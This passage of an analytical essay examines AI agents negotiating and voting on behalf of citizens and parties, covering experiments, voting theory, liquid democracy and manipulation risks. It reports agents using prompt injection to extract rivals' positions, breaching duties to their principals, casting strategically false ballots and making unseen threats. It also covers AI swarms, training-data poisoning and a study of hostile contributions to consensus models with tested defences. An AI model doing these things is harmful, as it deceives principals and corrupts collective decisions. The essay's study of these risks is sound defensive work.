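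The best agent overall reasoned step by step before making an offer. It listed its goals, set a walk-away price, guessed the other side's priorities and compared strategies. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the top 7% for both the value it created and the value it kept. The agent that kept the most value relied partly on prompt injection, text that tricked its opponents' models into revealing their positions.

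In this tournament the organisers assigned the payoffs, each deal was a one-off, and the negotiators had no voters to answer to. Parties in a parliament have to deal with each other repeatedly, which probably makes warmth more valuable. The tournament also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The trade-off between getting a deal and getting a good one is the result most likely to hold elsewhere, since researchers had long found it among human negotiators.

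### When one side has the better agent

Parties and citizens won't necessarily use the same model. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over real products, including cars and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, paid 7% to 14% less when buying from weaker models than when buying from a copy of itself. Weaker models buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more.

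The weaker agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, while the stronger models did so in 3% or less. All these models are now old, but an agent on somebody's phone may still be much weaker than the one it bargains with.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a small market in which AI agents traded real goods for their owners. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, 69 Anthropic employees each got $100 in December 2025, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and let their agents haggle for a week. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Agents running on Opus, Anthropic's larger model, sold items for $2.68 more on average than agents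 running on Haiku, its smaller one, and bought them for $2.45 less. Each difference is over a tenth of the average price of about $22. The people with weaker agents didn't notice they were doing worse.

They had little chance of noticing, since each person saw only her own deals. A citizen or a small party would be in the same position, so asking whether they are satisfied won't reveal the problem. Since the agents are software, a tester can rerun the same negotiation with the models swapped. If the side with the stronger model gets the better terms both times, the result reflects the model more than the parties' positions.

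*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions proposals to give everyone a basic agent and to use credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says neither is likely to solve the problem easily. Matching by ability makes sense in a market, where a buyer can find another seller, but in a parliament G has to bargain with T whatever model T uses. The parliament could instead give every party the same model. Instructions would still matter, as the tournament showed, but writing good ones costs far less than developing a better model.

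### Agents that give away their limits

Stating the principal's exact percentages gave an agent more influence in a discussion about dividing a budget, but revealing the principal's limit in a bargain can eliminate her gain. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured this with 1,764 scenarios in which agents negotiated for consumers over matters such as refunds, bills and deposits. When a simple rule-based agent added one sentence disclosing the principal's limit, the gain fell from 0.70 to zero. Liu programmed the other side to respond to disclosures in a fixed way, so the exact loss depends on that choice. But Zhu and colleagues saw the same problem between language models. Buyers' agents revealed their budgets despite being told not to, and some then paid more than the listed price.

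Liu also checked whether each agent kept its duties to its principal, who could refuse consent or tighten the mandate during the talks. Across all the models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty, with rates for individual models ranging from 18% to 96%. Counting completed deals would not have revealed these breaches. Liu tried better instructions and a check in ordinary software on one model, but neither helped much.

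Even an agent that keeps the limit secret may be influenced by it. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' agents with generous budgets accepted prices sooner and got smaller discounts, even though they were told to get the lowest price. If G tells its agent that it would accept 65% of the climate bill, the agent may stop bargaining there. G could instead give the agent a target of 100% and keep the 65% in separate software that only tells the agent whether an offer is acceptable. With this untested design, the agent could not reveal the limit, but an opponent could still find it by making many slightly different offers.

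A party that uses one agent for both mediation and bargaining should keep the notes for each separate. Candid notes help a mediator write a fair draft, but an opponent who saw them would learn what to offer.

### Simulated coalition talks

Coalition talks are the closest political equivalent to the bargains in these experiments, and their results are on record. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulates talks between the two governing parties in coalitions formed between 2011 and 2013 in Austria, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal. The agents took sentences from the parties' manifestos and had up to three rounds to bargain over each. They could support the sentence, oppose it, reword it or drop their opposition to something else in exchange. The system then predicted whether the real coalition agreement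 included all, part or none of the sentence.

With GPT-3.5, the scores for the twelve parties ranged from 36 to 53 out of 100, on a measure that gives each of the three answers equal weight. Random guessing would get at most about 33. The researchers conclude that simulating the negotiation helps, but their figures hardly support this. The bargaining agents averaged 46.5, and the same model averaged 45.7 when it read each sentence and guessed. The agents had even received feedback on how closely their results matched the real agreement. GPT-4 supplied the "correct" answers, and no human expert checked them.

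A newer simulation produces a whole agreement. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) recreated the coalition talks that followed Flanders' 2019 election between the nationalist N-VA, the Christian Democrats of CD&V and the liberals of Open Vld. They trained a separate version of one model on each party's manifesto, because chatbots are too agreeable to hold a party line for long. For each of 22 policy areas, the party agents stated their positions and red lines, and a formateur, the politician who leads such talks, drafted an agreement and revised it over four rounds.

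Another model then traced every provision back to its source. The researchers measured each party's influence by giving it three points for a manifesto promise that survived intact, two for a weakened promise and one for a promise that the agents merged with another party's. N-VA scored highest in all three runs.

| Party | Share of influence in the simulation | Share of the coalition's seats |
|---|---|---|
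| N-VA | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| CD&V | 31.8% | 27.1% |
| Open Vld | 28.2% | 22.9% |

The more even split in the simulation isn't necessarily a mistake. The coalition held 70 of 124 seats, and without its smallest member it would have had 54, short of a majority. Any party could therefore bring it down by leaving, which gives the small parties more leverage than their seats suggest.

But N-VA's lead is partly due to the design. The formateur ran on N-VA's version of the model, with instructions to act as a neutral broker. In early tests, moderate parties did better when the formateur was untrained, even though it had figures on each party's voting power. The choice of the formateur's model thus influenced which party did well, much as the largest party gains from leading real talks.

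Only 9.9% of the simulated provisions appeared in full in the real agreement, and another 35.9% appeared in part. The agents invented 22% of the provisions during the talks, with no basis in any manifesto, including a target of spending 1.15% of national income on education. The match was best on education and worst on finance, where parties have to decide who pays. Some of the match may come from training data, because the real agreement had been public for years when Google trained the underlying model. Van Mulders and colleagues leave comparisons with simpler systems to later work, so it isn't clear that the bargaining added anything here either.

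The more serious gap for use in real talks is that both studies take the coalition as given, so they leave out the disagreement point, which is what each party would get if talks failed. T might leave and govern with someone else, or force a new election that polls suggest it would win, and these alternatives largely determine what it can demand. Parties also trade ministries, which neither simulation includes. A party could use a simulation like this to look for compromises it has overlooked, provided somebody checks each one against the manifestos, but it has no reason yet to rely on one to predict what its partners will accept.

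### Bargains between millions of citizens

Some writers expect agents to bargain for individual citizens too, and expect this bargaining to replace many government decisions. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and its neighbours could agree on a price for the pollution without a regulator. In practice, it costs too much to find everyone affected, negotiate with them and enforce the result. Obadia (2026), in a research programme thesis for the British funding agency ARIA, argues that AI is sharply reducing these costs.

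Krier gives the fullest account in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In his main example, a parent's agent takes into account her child's asthma and charges diesel trucks for using her street. A delivery company's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route and picks the cheaper option. Ten thousand residents' agents could also instantly join together and name a single price for a factory's emissions.

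Bargaining is attractive because prices can show how much people care. In an ordinary vote, the parent's fear for her child counts the same as her neighbour's slight preference for faster deliveries. Bargaining can also settle thousands of small conflicts that no council has time for. Krier would still use equal votes for questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, and would rely on the state to enforce contracts and prevent catastrophes that nobody should be able to buy permission to cause.

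Nobody has tested this at close to the scale he describes. The nearest evidence is the market in which Anthropic's employees traded their own belongings under rules they had accepted.

**Starting rights.** Bargaining can begin only when everyone knows who holds which right, and the assignment of rights can decide the outcome. Suppose Ruth wouldn't accept trucks on her street for less than €50 a month, but can pay only €10 to keep them away. The route is worth €30 a month to the delivery company. If Ruth has a right to clean air, the company won't pay the €50 she wants, and the trucks stay away. If the company has a right to use the street, Ruth can't pay the €30 it would want, and the trucks come. Krier accepts that starting rights affect the result, and would leave them to existing law and democratic politics. This is reasonable, but it means that agents don't settle the most important part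 of the dispute. He would also fund basic agents for people who can't afford one, which would help Ruth negotiate, but she would still have only €10 to offer.

**Holdouts.** When a project needs everybody's consent, each person can hold out for a very high price. Krier suggests that homeowners privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and that software turn these into one offer to the developer. An owner can still gain by exaggerating, although Krier thinks that giving everyone the same price would remove the incentive. Suppose three owners would accept €10,000, €20,000 and €40,000, and the project is worth €200,000 to the developer. The lowest common price that satisfies all three is €40,000. If the third owner claims €60,000, the total rises from €120,000 to €180,000, the developer still agrees, and she gets €20,000 more.

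Some rules make it always safe for owners to be honest. The best known pays each owner the highest amount she could have claimed without stopping the project. Here the owners would receive €140,000, €150,000 and €170,000. That totals €460,000 for a project worth €200,000, so somebody else would have to cover the difference. Krier's other idea, taxing people on the value they claim, makes exaggeration costly, but it also taxes people who truly don't want to sell.

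**Disputed harm.** Ruth's agent can't set a sensible price for diesel fumes if nobody agrees how much damage they do. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, think Coasean bargaining and conventional pollution taxes both work poorly in such cases. They propose payments based on how far each participant's behaviour differs from the average and on a result everyone can observe, which for Ruth's street might be measured air quality. Participants wouldn't have to reveal what they privately know, and their agents wouldn't have to haggle.

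**Broken promises.** Suppose the parliament votes on the climate bill first. Once it has passed, G can vote against the tax bill and keep 10 instead of 7, which leaves T with −4. If T expects this, it refuses the deal and both get nothing. The parties can put both measures in one bill, but the next parliament can repeal half of it. Agents can't remove this risk with a contract in countries such as France and Germany, where nobody can legally bind a legislator's vote.

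For deals between private parties, Krier proposes that software hold the money until both sides have done what they agreed to, with courts as a last resort. He concedes that this doesn't work against a government, because no outside authority can force it to keep its word. He argues instead that public records of every deal would make it more embarrassing for a government to break a promise. That may restrain a government that faces a close election, but probably not one that expects to win easily.

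**Threats.** An agent can improve its position by making the other side's fallback worse. In the Nash solution, T gets the same 90% climate bill if it has no other offer but can threaten to do something that would take 7.5 points from G and none from T. An agent that searches thousands of options for leverage will find more threats than a human negotiator would, and its principal may never learn which ones it used. Large-scale bargaining creates a similar incentive. If residents pay trucks to avoid their street, a company with no deliveries there has a reason to announce some so that it gets paid too. A mandate should therefore list the threats that the agent may not make, and the agent's log should record every threat it makes.

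**Some rights should not be for sale.** G and T can trade votes openly, but a citizen who sells her vote commits a crime in most democracies. The secret ballot helps enforce the ban, because a buyer can't check how the seller voted. An agent that votes for her and keeps a record would remove that protection, and the people most likely to sell would be those who need the money. Krier expects agents to pay on some issues and vote on others, but somebody has to decide which issues are settled by payment and which by vote, and the rich have an interest in that decision.

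The difficulty also arises outside elections. In another of Krier's examples, a woman in labour needs the quickest route to hospital, and her neighbours' agents drop their road fees because the neighbours want her to get there. A law that gives emergencies the right of way would produce the same result even if one of the neighbours didn't care.

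## Turning many agents' positions into one decision

When agents don't reach agreement by arguing or bargaining, somebody has to count their positions. Voters' patience has long limited which rules can be used for this. Few people would rank 40 draft statements about bus fares, which means comparing 780 pairs, but an agent can do it in seconds and redo the ranking when somebody adds another statement.

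Ruth's agent can rank all 40 statements, but if she has views on only five, it has to guess where to place the other 35. Agents running on the same model will tend to make similar guesses. Habermolt requires a complete ranking from every agent. Letting agents leave statements tied or unranked keeps more of this guesswork out of the count.

### Majority vote, the Borda count and the Schulze method

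With two options, majority vote is hard to improve on. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets an extra vote break a tie but never hurt the option it supports. It also gives voters no reason to vote against their own preferences.

With three options, there may be no majority for anything. Suppose 11 agents rank night buses (N), cycle lanes (C) and lower fares (F):

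| Agents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | N | C | F |
| 4 | C | F | N |
| 2 | F | N | C |

No option is the first choice of six agents. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. Cycle lanes win with 13 points, ahead of night buses with 12 and lower fares with 8.

The Schulze method, which Habermolt uses, compares options in pairs. Night buses beat cycle lanes by 7 to 4, cycle lanes beat lower fares by 9 to 2, and lower fares beat night buses by 6 to 5. These results form a circle, so every option loses to another one. The method resolves this by comparing chains of victories. A chain's strength is its lowest winning score. Lower fares beat night buses directly, with a strength of 6. Night buses beat lower fares through cycle lanes, with wins of 7 and 9, so that chain has a strength of 7 and night buses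 rank above lower fares. Night buses also rank above cycle lanes, by 7 to 6, so they win.

Neither result is wrong. Cycle lanes do well under Borda because only two agents rank them last, while the Schulze method in effect sets aside the narrowest of the three defeats.

The difference between the two rules matters more when agents can add their own proposals. Suppose 60 of 100 agents prefer night buses to cycle lanes. Someone then proposes a second cycle lane plan, which every agent ranks just below the first. Night buses now get 120 Borda points from their 60 supporters. The first cycle lane plan gets 60 points from those agents and 80 from the other 40, so it wins with 140, although no agent has changed its mind. Under the Schulze method, night buses still beat both plans by 60 to 40. An agent can easily write a near-copy of a proposal, so the Borda count is a poor choice for any platform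 that allows it.

### Dividing a budget

In the experiments by Anthis and colleagues, a language model called the Policy Writer turned the agents' arguments into a budget, and overstating demands had no advantage over giving honest numbers. A simpler rule is to average the budgets the agents ask for. Anyone can check the result, but an agent can move it toward what its principal wants by overstating its demand. Suppose five agents want buses to get 20%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 60% of the money. The average is 36%. If the last agent asks for 100% instead, the average rises to 44%, which is closer to the 60% its principal wants.

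Each exaggeration has less effect in a large electorate, but agents still have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 60% of a town's agents want buses to get 40% of the budget, and the rest want 20%. If all the agents answer honestly, the average is 32%. If everyone exaggerates as far as it helps, the second group asks for zero and the first group raises its requests until the average reaches 40%. The larger group then gets what it wants, just as it would if the smaller group hadn't voted.

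Using the median, or middle value, avoids this. In the group of five, the median is 30% whether the last agent asks for 60% or 100%. But the medians for separate budget items may not add up to 100%. If three agents want to split the money 60–20–20, 20–60–20 and 20–20–60, the median for each item is 20%, which leaves 40% unspent. Computer scientists have designed rules that add fictitious ballots and adjust them until the medians add up to 100%. Under these rules, nobody gains by exaggerating if each person judges a budget by the sum of its differences from her preferred budget, the measure that Anthis and colleagues used.

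### Several statements instead of one

The rules above pick one winner, so the result may entirely leave out a minority's clear position. If the group doesn't need a single text, it can publish a slate, a short list of statements that represents different subgroups in proportion to their size. According to Low and colleagues, Fish and colleagues (2025) provide guarantees of such proportional representation for opinions that people express in their own words. Fish and colleagues call their approach generative social choice, because a language model generates the options instead of choosing from a fixed list.

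With 100 principals and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure searches all possible groups of 20 for the statement whose lowest rating within a group is highest. It assigns the statement to that group, removes those people, and repeats the search among the other 80. Suppose 60 people would accept higher fares if night buses started first, 20 want free travel for teenagers, and 20 oppose any increase. The first group would get three statements, which could reflect differences within it, and each of the others would get one. If only one statement were chosen, it would probably represent only the 60.

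The language model writes a statement for a group and predicts how each person would rate statements they haven't seen. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model does both perfectly. Even if the proof is correct, a model that predicts the ratings of recent immigrants badly may give them a statement that doesn't reflect their views.

A slate also eases Habermolt's trade-off between statements that everyone recognises and statements an official can use, since each statement only has to satisfy its own group. It suits a consultation, or a party that wants to show where its members differ, but someone else still has to make the decision, such as setting the bus fare.

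### Why every ranking rule can reward a false ballot

An agent told to get the best result for Ruth may do better by submitting a ranking that misstates her preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and independently by Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, shows that the designer can't fix this with a better way to count rankings.

Let f be a rule that takes a ranking from each of a fixed number of voters and returns one winner, with no element of chance. The voters may rank the options in any order, and at least three of the options can win under some set of ballots. Then at least one of two things is true:

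1. One voter is a dictator, which means that the rule always elects the highest on her ballot of the options that can win.
2. There is some set of honest rankings R and some voter i who can do better with a false ranking Rᵢ′. In symbols, f(Rᵢ′, R₋ᵢ) is higher in her honest ranking Rᵢ than f(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ), where R₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's ballots.

Borda and Schulze both meet these conditions once they have a fixed way of breaking ties, and neither has a dictator, so a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot under either. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. A method can avoid the problem by not meeting one of the conditions. Majority vote avoids it because only two options can win. The median avoids it because it assumes that people prefer amounts closer to their ideal, which rules out some rankings. Drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice also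 avoids it, but Gibbard thought this left too much to chance. Letting agents give scores instead of rankings doesn't help. Gibbard proved more generally that, in any non-dictatorial system with three or more possible results and no element of chance, a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on how the others vote.

In ordinary elections, strategic voting takes more effort than most people will make. A voter would have to estimate everyone else's rankings, work out the result of each ballot she might cast, and pick the best. Computational difficulty protects elections poorly against software, although some hoped it would help because computer scientists have proved that, for some rules with many options, finding such a ballot can be extremely hard in the worst case. With only three options, an agent can try all six possible rankings. Under Borda, an agent with good information doesn't need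 to search. It puts the option it wants to win first and ranks the others from least to most threatening.

The information an agent needs to rank strategically is also easier to get. An agent may have read the whole discussion, and agents running on the same model should be fairly good at predicting one another. Habermolt even displays how the agents have ranked each statement and lets every ranking change at any time. This helps users correct mistakes, but it also lets a strategic agent see the other rankings and adjust its own in response.

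### A Borda vote that everyone loses

Suppose three agents have principals who rank the options A, B, C, and two have principals who rank them B, C, A. The agents in each group run on the same model and reason alike, so they cast the same ballot without coordinating. Under the Borda count, honest ballots elect B. The table shows what happens if the groups take turns responding to each other's latest ballots.

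| Step | Three agents report | Two agents report | Points for A, B, C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ballots | A, B, C | B, C, A | 6, 7, 2 | B |
| The three reply | A, C, B | B, C, A | 6, 4, 5 | A |
| The two reply | A, C, B | C, B, A | 6, 2, 7 | C |
| The three reply again | A, B, C | C, B, A | 6, 5, 4 | A |
| The two reply again | A, B, C | B, C, A | 6, 7, 2 | B |

The three agents first move B to the bottom of their rankings, which elects A. The other two can no longer elect B, so they settle for C, their second choice. If voting closes at that point, C wins. Each agent has responded sensibly on its principal's behalf, yet all five principals rank C below B.

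C's victory is unstable. The three agents can restore A by going back to their honest ballots, the other two can then restore B, and the cycle repeats. As long as each side votes as a block, one side can always get a result it prefers by changing its ballots, so the winner depends on when voting closes.

Hiding the ballots until everyone has voted would keep agents from changing their votes in response to one another. Software can do this in two stages, known as commit and reveal. Each agent first submits a scrambled ballot that it can't change later, then unlocks it after the deadline. Xia and colleagues list a proposed Ethereum standard for councils of AI agents that uses this method. An agent may still guess how the others will vote and misstate its principal's preferences. The designer could also require every agent to rank honestly, and have auditors compare a sample of ballots with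 the agents' notes on their principals. This check isn't available for human voters, who don't leave such notes.

### Delegation through chains of voters

Liquid democracy would let Ruth delegate her vote to a person or agent who knows more, either directly or through a chain of delegates. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia asked in *Liquid Democracy* whether this leads to better decisions than direct voting.

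In the model, one of two options is correct, and each voter has some chance of choosing it, called her competence. This fits a question such as whether higher fares would cover the cost of night buses, but not whether night buses are worth having. Each voter knows some of the others and may delegate only to those whose competence exceeds hers by at least a set margin. This assumption strongly favors delegation, since nobody ever delegates to someone less competent.

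Delegation can still make a group's decisions less accurate. Suppose 101 voters make independent mistakes, and each is right two-thirds of the time except for one expert, who is right 80% of the time. A direct majority vote gives the correct answer more than 99.9% of the time, because the mistakes largely cancel out. If everyone else delegates to the expert, the group is right only 80% of the time.

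A cleverer way for each voter to choose a delegate doesn't solve the problem. Kahng and colleagues consider local methods, in which each voter's decision depends only on whom she knows and which of them she considers more competent than herself. They show that no local method can clearly beat direct voting in at least some large electorates while also ensuring that any loss compared with direct voting shrinks towards zero as electorates grow. To beat direct voting, a method must sometimes tell a voter to delegate. It is then possible to construct a large network in which many voters are in that position and all know the same few experts. Each voter sees only her own acquaintances, so she can't tell that many others are delegating to the same people. The chance that all the experts are wrong doesn't shrink as the network grows, and when they are wrong, the votes they have collected decide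 the result.

A central system can avoid this because it can see how many votes each delegate holds. Kahng and colleagues describe one that caps the number, and prove that it meets both requirements if nobody's competence is too close to 0 or 1. Their proof requires a cap that rises with the size of the electorate, n, but more slowly than √(log n), which is only about 3.7 for a million voters.

*In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) reaches a more favourable result without a cap. In its models, voters may delegate to anyone, and chance plays a larger part in whom they choose. In one version, less competent voters are more likely to delegate, but they pick somebody completely at random. Delegation still helps, because the people who keep their votes are more competent on average. In another, voters somewhat favour competent delegates. In both versions, the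 most votes any one person collects grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the electorate's size, so no delegate becomes powerful enough to do much harm.

Which result applies depends on whether people spread their delegations or concentrate them on one person. In the German Pirate Party, which used liquid democracy software, one professor collected so many votes that Der Spiegel described his vote as "like a decree". Agents could make this concentration more common. If an app recommends the same highly rated transport agent to everyone, it creates the kind of network in which delegation does the most harm.

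An agent can control the result with a minority of the votes. Suppose 1,000 people vote, and 300 of them delegate to one agent that is right 80% of the time. The other 700 are each right two times in three, which gives about 467 correct votes and 233 wrong ones, a lead of 234. When the agent is wrong, its 300 votes overturn that lead almost every time. The electorate's accuracy drops from nearly 100% without delegation to about 80%, even though everyone who delegated chose a better-informed delegate. A cap on the votes each agent can hold would prevent this, but not if the 300 people spread their votes over 100 agents that run on the same model and make the same mistakes. The cap should apply to the model as well as the agent.

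Even independent delegates can fail together if they rely on a public signal that arrives after people have chosen them. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) studies such votes, where the signal might be an audit or a misleading report. Suppose ordinary voters are right 60% of the time whatever the report says, while experts who rely on it are right 95% of the time if it is accurate and 40% if it is misleading. Accurate and misleading reports are equally likely. A large electorate voting directly would nearly always be right, while one that delegates to many such experts would be right only when the report is accurate, which is half the time. This happens even though each expert, at 67.5% on average, is right more often than an ordinary voter.

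Gilbert and colleagues' most cautious remedy is for voters to delegate only to someone more competent than they are in both situations. Few delegates may qualify, so the researchers also analyse looser rules that let a delegate be slightly worse in one situation. All these rules assume that voters have reliable information about who is better and when. Getting that information about an AI delegate would mean testing it on both accurate and misleading reports, and repeating the tests after every model update.

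Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* that delegation also lets outsiders interfere through forms of control and bribery that don't exist in direct voting.

### Standing in for absent voters

A committee or small community that votes repeatedly can protect a minority by letting it win some of the time. Perpetual voting rules do this by giving more influence to people who have often lost. Under one such rule, Perpetual Consensus, every voter starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. Every voter then gains 1, and the winner's supporters together lose an amount equal to the number of voters.

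Suppose a majority of 14 and a minority of 6 disagree. The majority wins the first vote, and each of its members gives up 20 ÷ 14, or about 1.43, in voting weight. The majority's members now have a weight of 0.57 each, or 8 in total, while the minority's members have 2 each, or 12 in total, so the minority wins the next vote.

Absences distort this system, because someone who misses five votes gains 1 in weight each time and never loses any, so she returns with a weight of 6. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) proposes that software vote for absent members, and tests the idea in a simulation. Each artificial delegate acts for one person and can't pass the vote on. It is a simple statistical model, not a language model, and uses the options a voter approved in the past to estimate how much she cares about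 features such as cost.

Shah and colleagues simulated an electorate of 20 voters, split into groups of 14 and 6, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. They ran the simulation 100 times with full turnout, with some voters absent, and with delegates voting in place of the absent voters. They measured how long any voter went without a result they approved of, how unequal the voters' influence was, and how closely voters' share of successes matched the support for their views.

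Absence made the first two measures clearly worse under Perpetual Consensus and a similar rule. The delegates made up for most of this, and fairness stayed reasonably stable until voters missed more than half the votes, which left the delegates too few past votes to learn from. Shah and colleagues are inconsistent about how the delegates compared with full turnout. In the introduction, they write that the results were typically not significantly different. In the discussion, they write that waiting times and inequality were significantly better than with full turnout, but also that the averages rose slightly, which would mean less fairness. The introduction's version is more plausible. On the third measure, the delegates did slightly worse than full turnout under the same two rules.

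A review by Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, makes Shah and colleagues' findings sound stronger than they are. It presents the work as participatory budgeting, where residents decide how to spend public money, and reports that the delegates' results align with those under full turnout. But the simulation picks one option per round and doesn't divide any money. Shah and colleagues also count a round as a match if the delegates' result is the same as either the result with full turnout or the result without the absent voters, so delegates that never changed a result would get a perfect score.

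The assumptions also favour the delegates. The simulated voters approve an option if a weighted sum of its features is high enough, and the delegate estimates exactly those weights. Real people don't follow a formula that the developer already knows. The simulated voters also never change their preferences or talk to one another, and those in both groups are equally likely to be absent. In a real town, the residents who miss the most votes may well be those with the least time and money, and their delegates would have the least data to learn from.

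The voters also don't act strategically, although Perpetual Consensus rewards it. An agent that expects its favourite option to win anyway can withhold its approval. Its weight then rises from 1 to 2 instead of falling to 0.57, which gives it more influence over the next vote. An agent that can predict the other votes would quickly discover this.

### Choosing a rule

A designer has to weigh how well a rule resists strategic voting, how it treats minorities, and whether people can check the result.

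| Rule | Resistance to strategy | Protection of minorities | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, two options | Full | None | Very easy |
| Borda count | Weak, and vulnerable to near-copies | Limited, through compromise options | Easy |
| Schulze method | Incomplete, but handles near-copies | None | Moderate |
| Average of budgets | Weak | Proportional if everyone is honest | Very easy |
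| Medians with fictitious ballots | Full, if people judge budgets by total difference | Varies with the version | Moderate |
| Proportional slate | Depends on how the agents report opinions | Strong | Hard, since a model writes and rates the texts |
| Perpetual Consensus | Weak against withheld approvals | Strong over many votes | Moderate, if the weights are public |

Reducing every decision to two options gives power to whoever chooses the pairs, even if it seems to solve the problem of strategic voting. In the example with 11 agents, the organiser can make any of the three options win by choosing which pair goes first. Night buses, for instance, win if the agents first vote between cycle lanes and lower fares and then between the winner and night buses. If there are three or more serious options, the agents should rank them all at once on sealed ballots counted with the Schulze method.

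A rule for combining positions can protect a minority only if groups can share the outcome. A budget can be divided, a consultation can publish several statements, and a committee that meets every month can let different groups win in turn. None of this is possible in a single vote on a bus fare, so the protection has to come from outside the counting of votes, for example from a legal right or a requirement for a larger majority.

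People should be able to check the count without trusting the agents' developer. Publishing every ballot would allow this, but a long ranking can identify the person behind it. Ten options can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, so someone who bribed or threatened a citizen could order them to submit an unusual ranking and then look for it in the list. Publishing a table of how many agents preferred each option to every other option is much safer. Ten options form only 45 pairs, and a newspaper can calculate both the Borda and the Schulze winner from the table. An independent auditor would still have to confirm that the table matches the ballots.

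## How the process can be manipulated or captured

An honest count still gives the wrong result if some ballots come from people who don't exist or from agents that somebody has tampered with. No state yet counts agents' votes, so there are no political cases to study. The evidence comes from experiments, blockchain votes, a small market and social media campaigns, and applying it to public votes takes some guesswork.

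### Outsiders who invent participants

Suppose 1,000 residents send agents to vote on the fare increase, and 520 agents favour it. An outsider could defeat the increase with just 41 fake residents whose agents vote against it. Before the vote, an agent drafting a compromise for the group will also try to satisfy the fake residents' objections, which no real resident holds.

Creating fake online personas used to take a lot of labour. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in Science in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI agents to overcome the limits of such human-run operations. The agents in a swarm keep lasting identities and memories,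 pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) uses the term "swarm" only for systems with some independence, which excludes a team of people who write their posts with a chatbot.

The main political danger is that fake personas can make a view look like the majority's. People adjust their opinions to what others seem to think, so a few thousand such personas can change real people's minds. Schroeder and colleagues treat AI-supported interference in elections as documented, citing campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States in 2024. They present the wider harms of AI swarms as possibilities that depend on how platforms are designed and regulated.

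Platforms usually look for accounts that behave too much alike to be independent. This works badly for representative agents, because honest agents can also sound alike, as many of Habermolt's did, and a detector might flag them too. An organiser has to check the people behind the agents as well as what the agents write.

Proof of personhood is supposed to show that each account belongs to one unique human. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, followed Idena, a blockchain project that tried it from 2019 to 2022. The checks verified humans, but hidden pools of accounts soon emerged, most of them controlled by "puppeteers". According to the paper, the puppeteers at best paid people to prove their uniqueness from time to time and hand over the secret keys to their accounts.

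Agents would probably make it easier for one person to control another's verified account. A resident could pass the check in person and let somebody else write her agent's instructions, and the account would still belong to a real human. An auditor could look for such accounts by privately asking a random sample of residents about the positions their agents have taken. If 5% of accounts are under someone else's control, a sample of 100 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. The auditor would still have to recognise it, but a resident who has never heard of her agent's positions is a strong sign that someone else controls the account.

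An outsider may be able to manipulate the process without joining it. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. The network is probably aimed at the software that collects training text for language models. False stories that get into that text could become part of the defaults an agent uses when its notes on a citizen don't cover an issue. The network's effect on how an agent would vote is a guess.

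### Hostile text from a rival participant

A language model receives its instructions and the participants' contributions as text, so a participant can write a contribution that changes what the model does. This is called prompt injection, and access controls can't prevent it in a process where anyone can contribute.

Gudiño-Rosero studied how often one hostile contribution changes a group's consensus statement, and which defences help. He used opinions that people in the United Kingdom wrote in 2023 for a trial of the Habermas Machine. The test covered 62 yes-or-no policy questions, each answered by three to six people. Seven fairly small models wrote statements from the real opinions, then wrote new ones after he replaced one opinion with a hostile text. A classifier labelled every statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous. He kept only the pairs in which the first statement matched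 the majority's view, which left 35,521.

He then tested defences on one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how often the label changed as he added each defence to the ones before it.

| Defence | Statements whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| Opinions reduced to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Training the model to count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

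The detector caught 99.3% of the hostile texts and deleted none of the real opinions, but it helped surprisingly little. With nearly all the attacks gone, most of the remaining failures must have another cause. Gudiño-Rosero notes that untrained models are bad at identifying a majority, and losing one opinion out of five may be enough to cause errors. A model that used a calculator to tally the positions changed its label in 29.6% of cases without retraining. A designer could therefore fix part of the problem by having ordinary software count the positions and giving the model the result.

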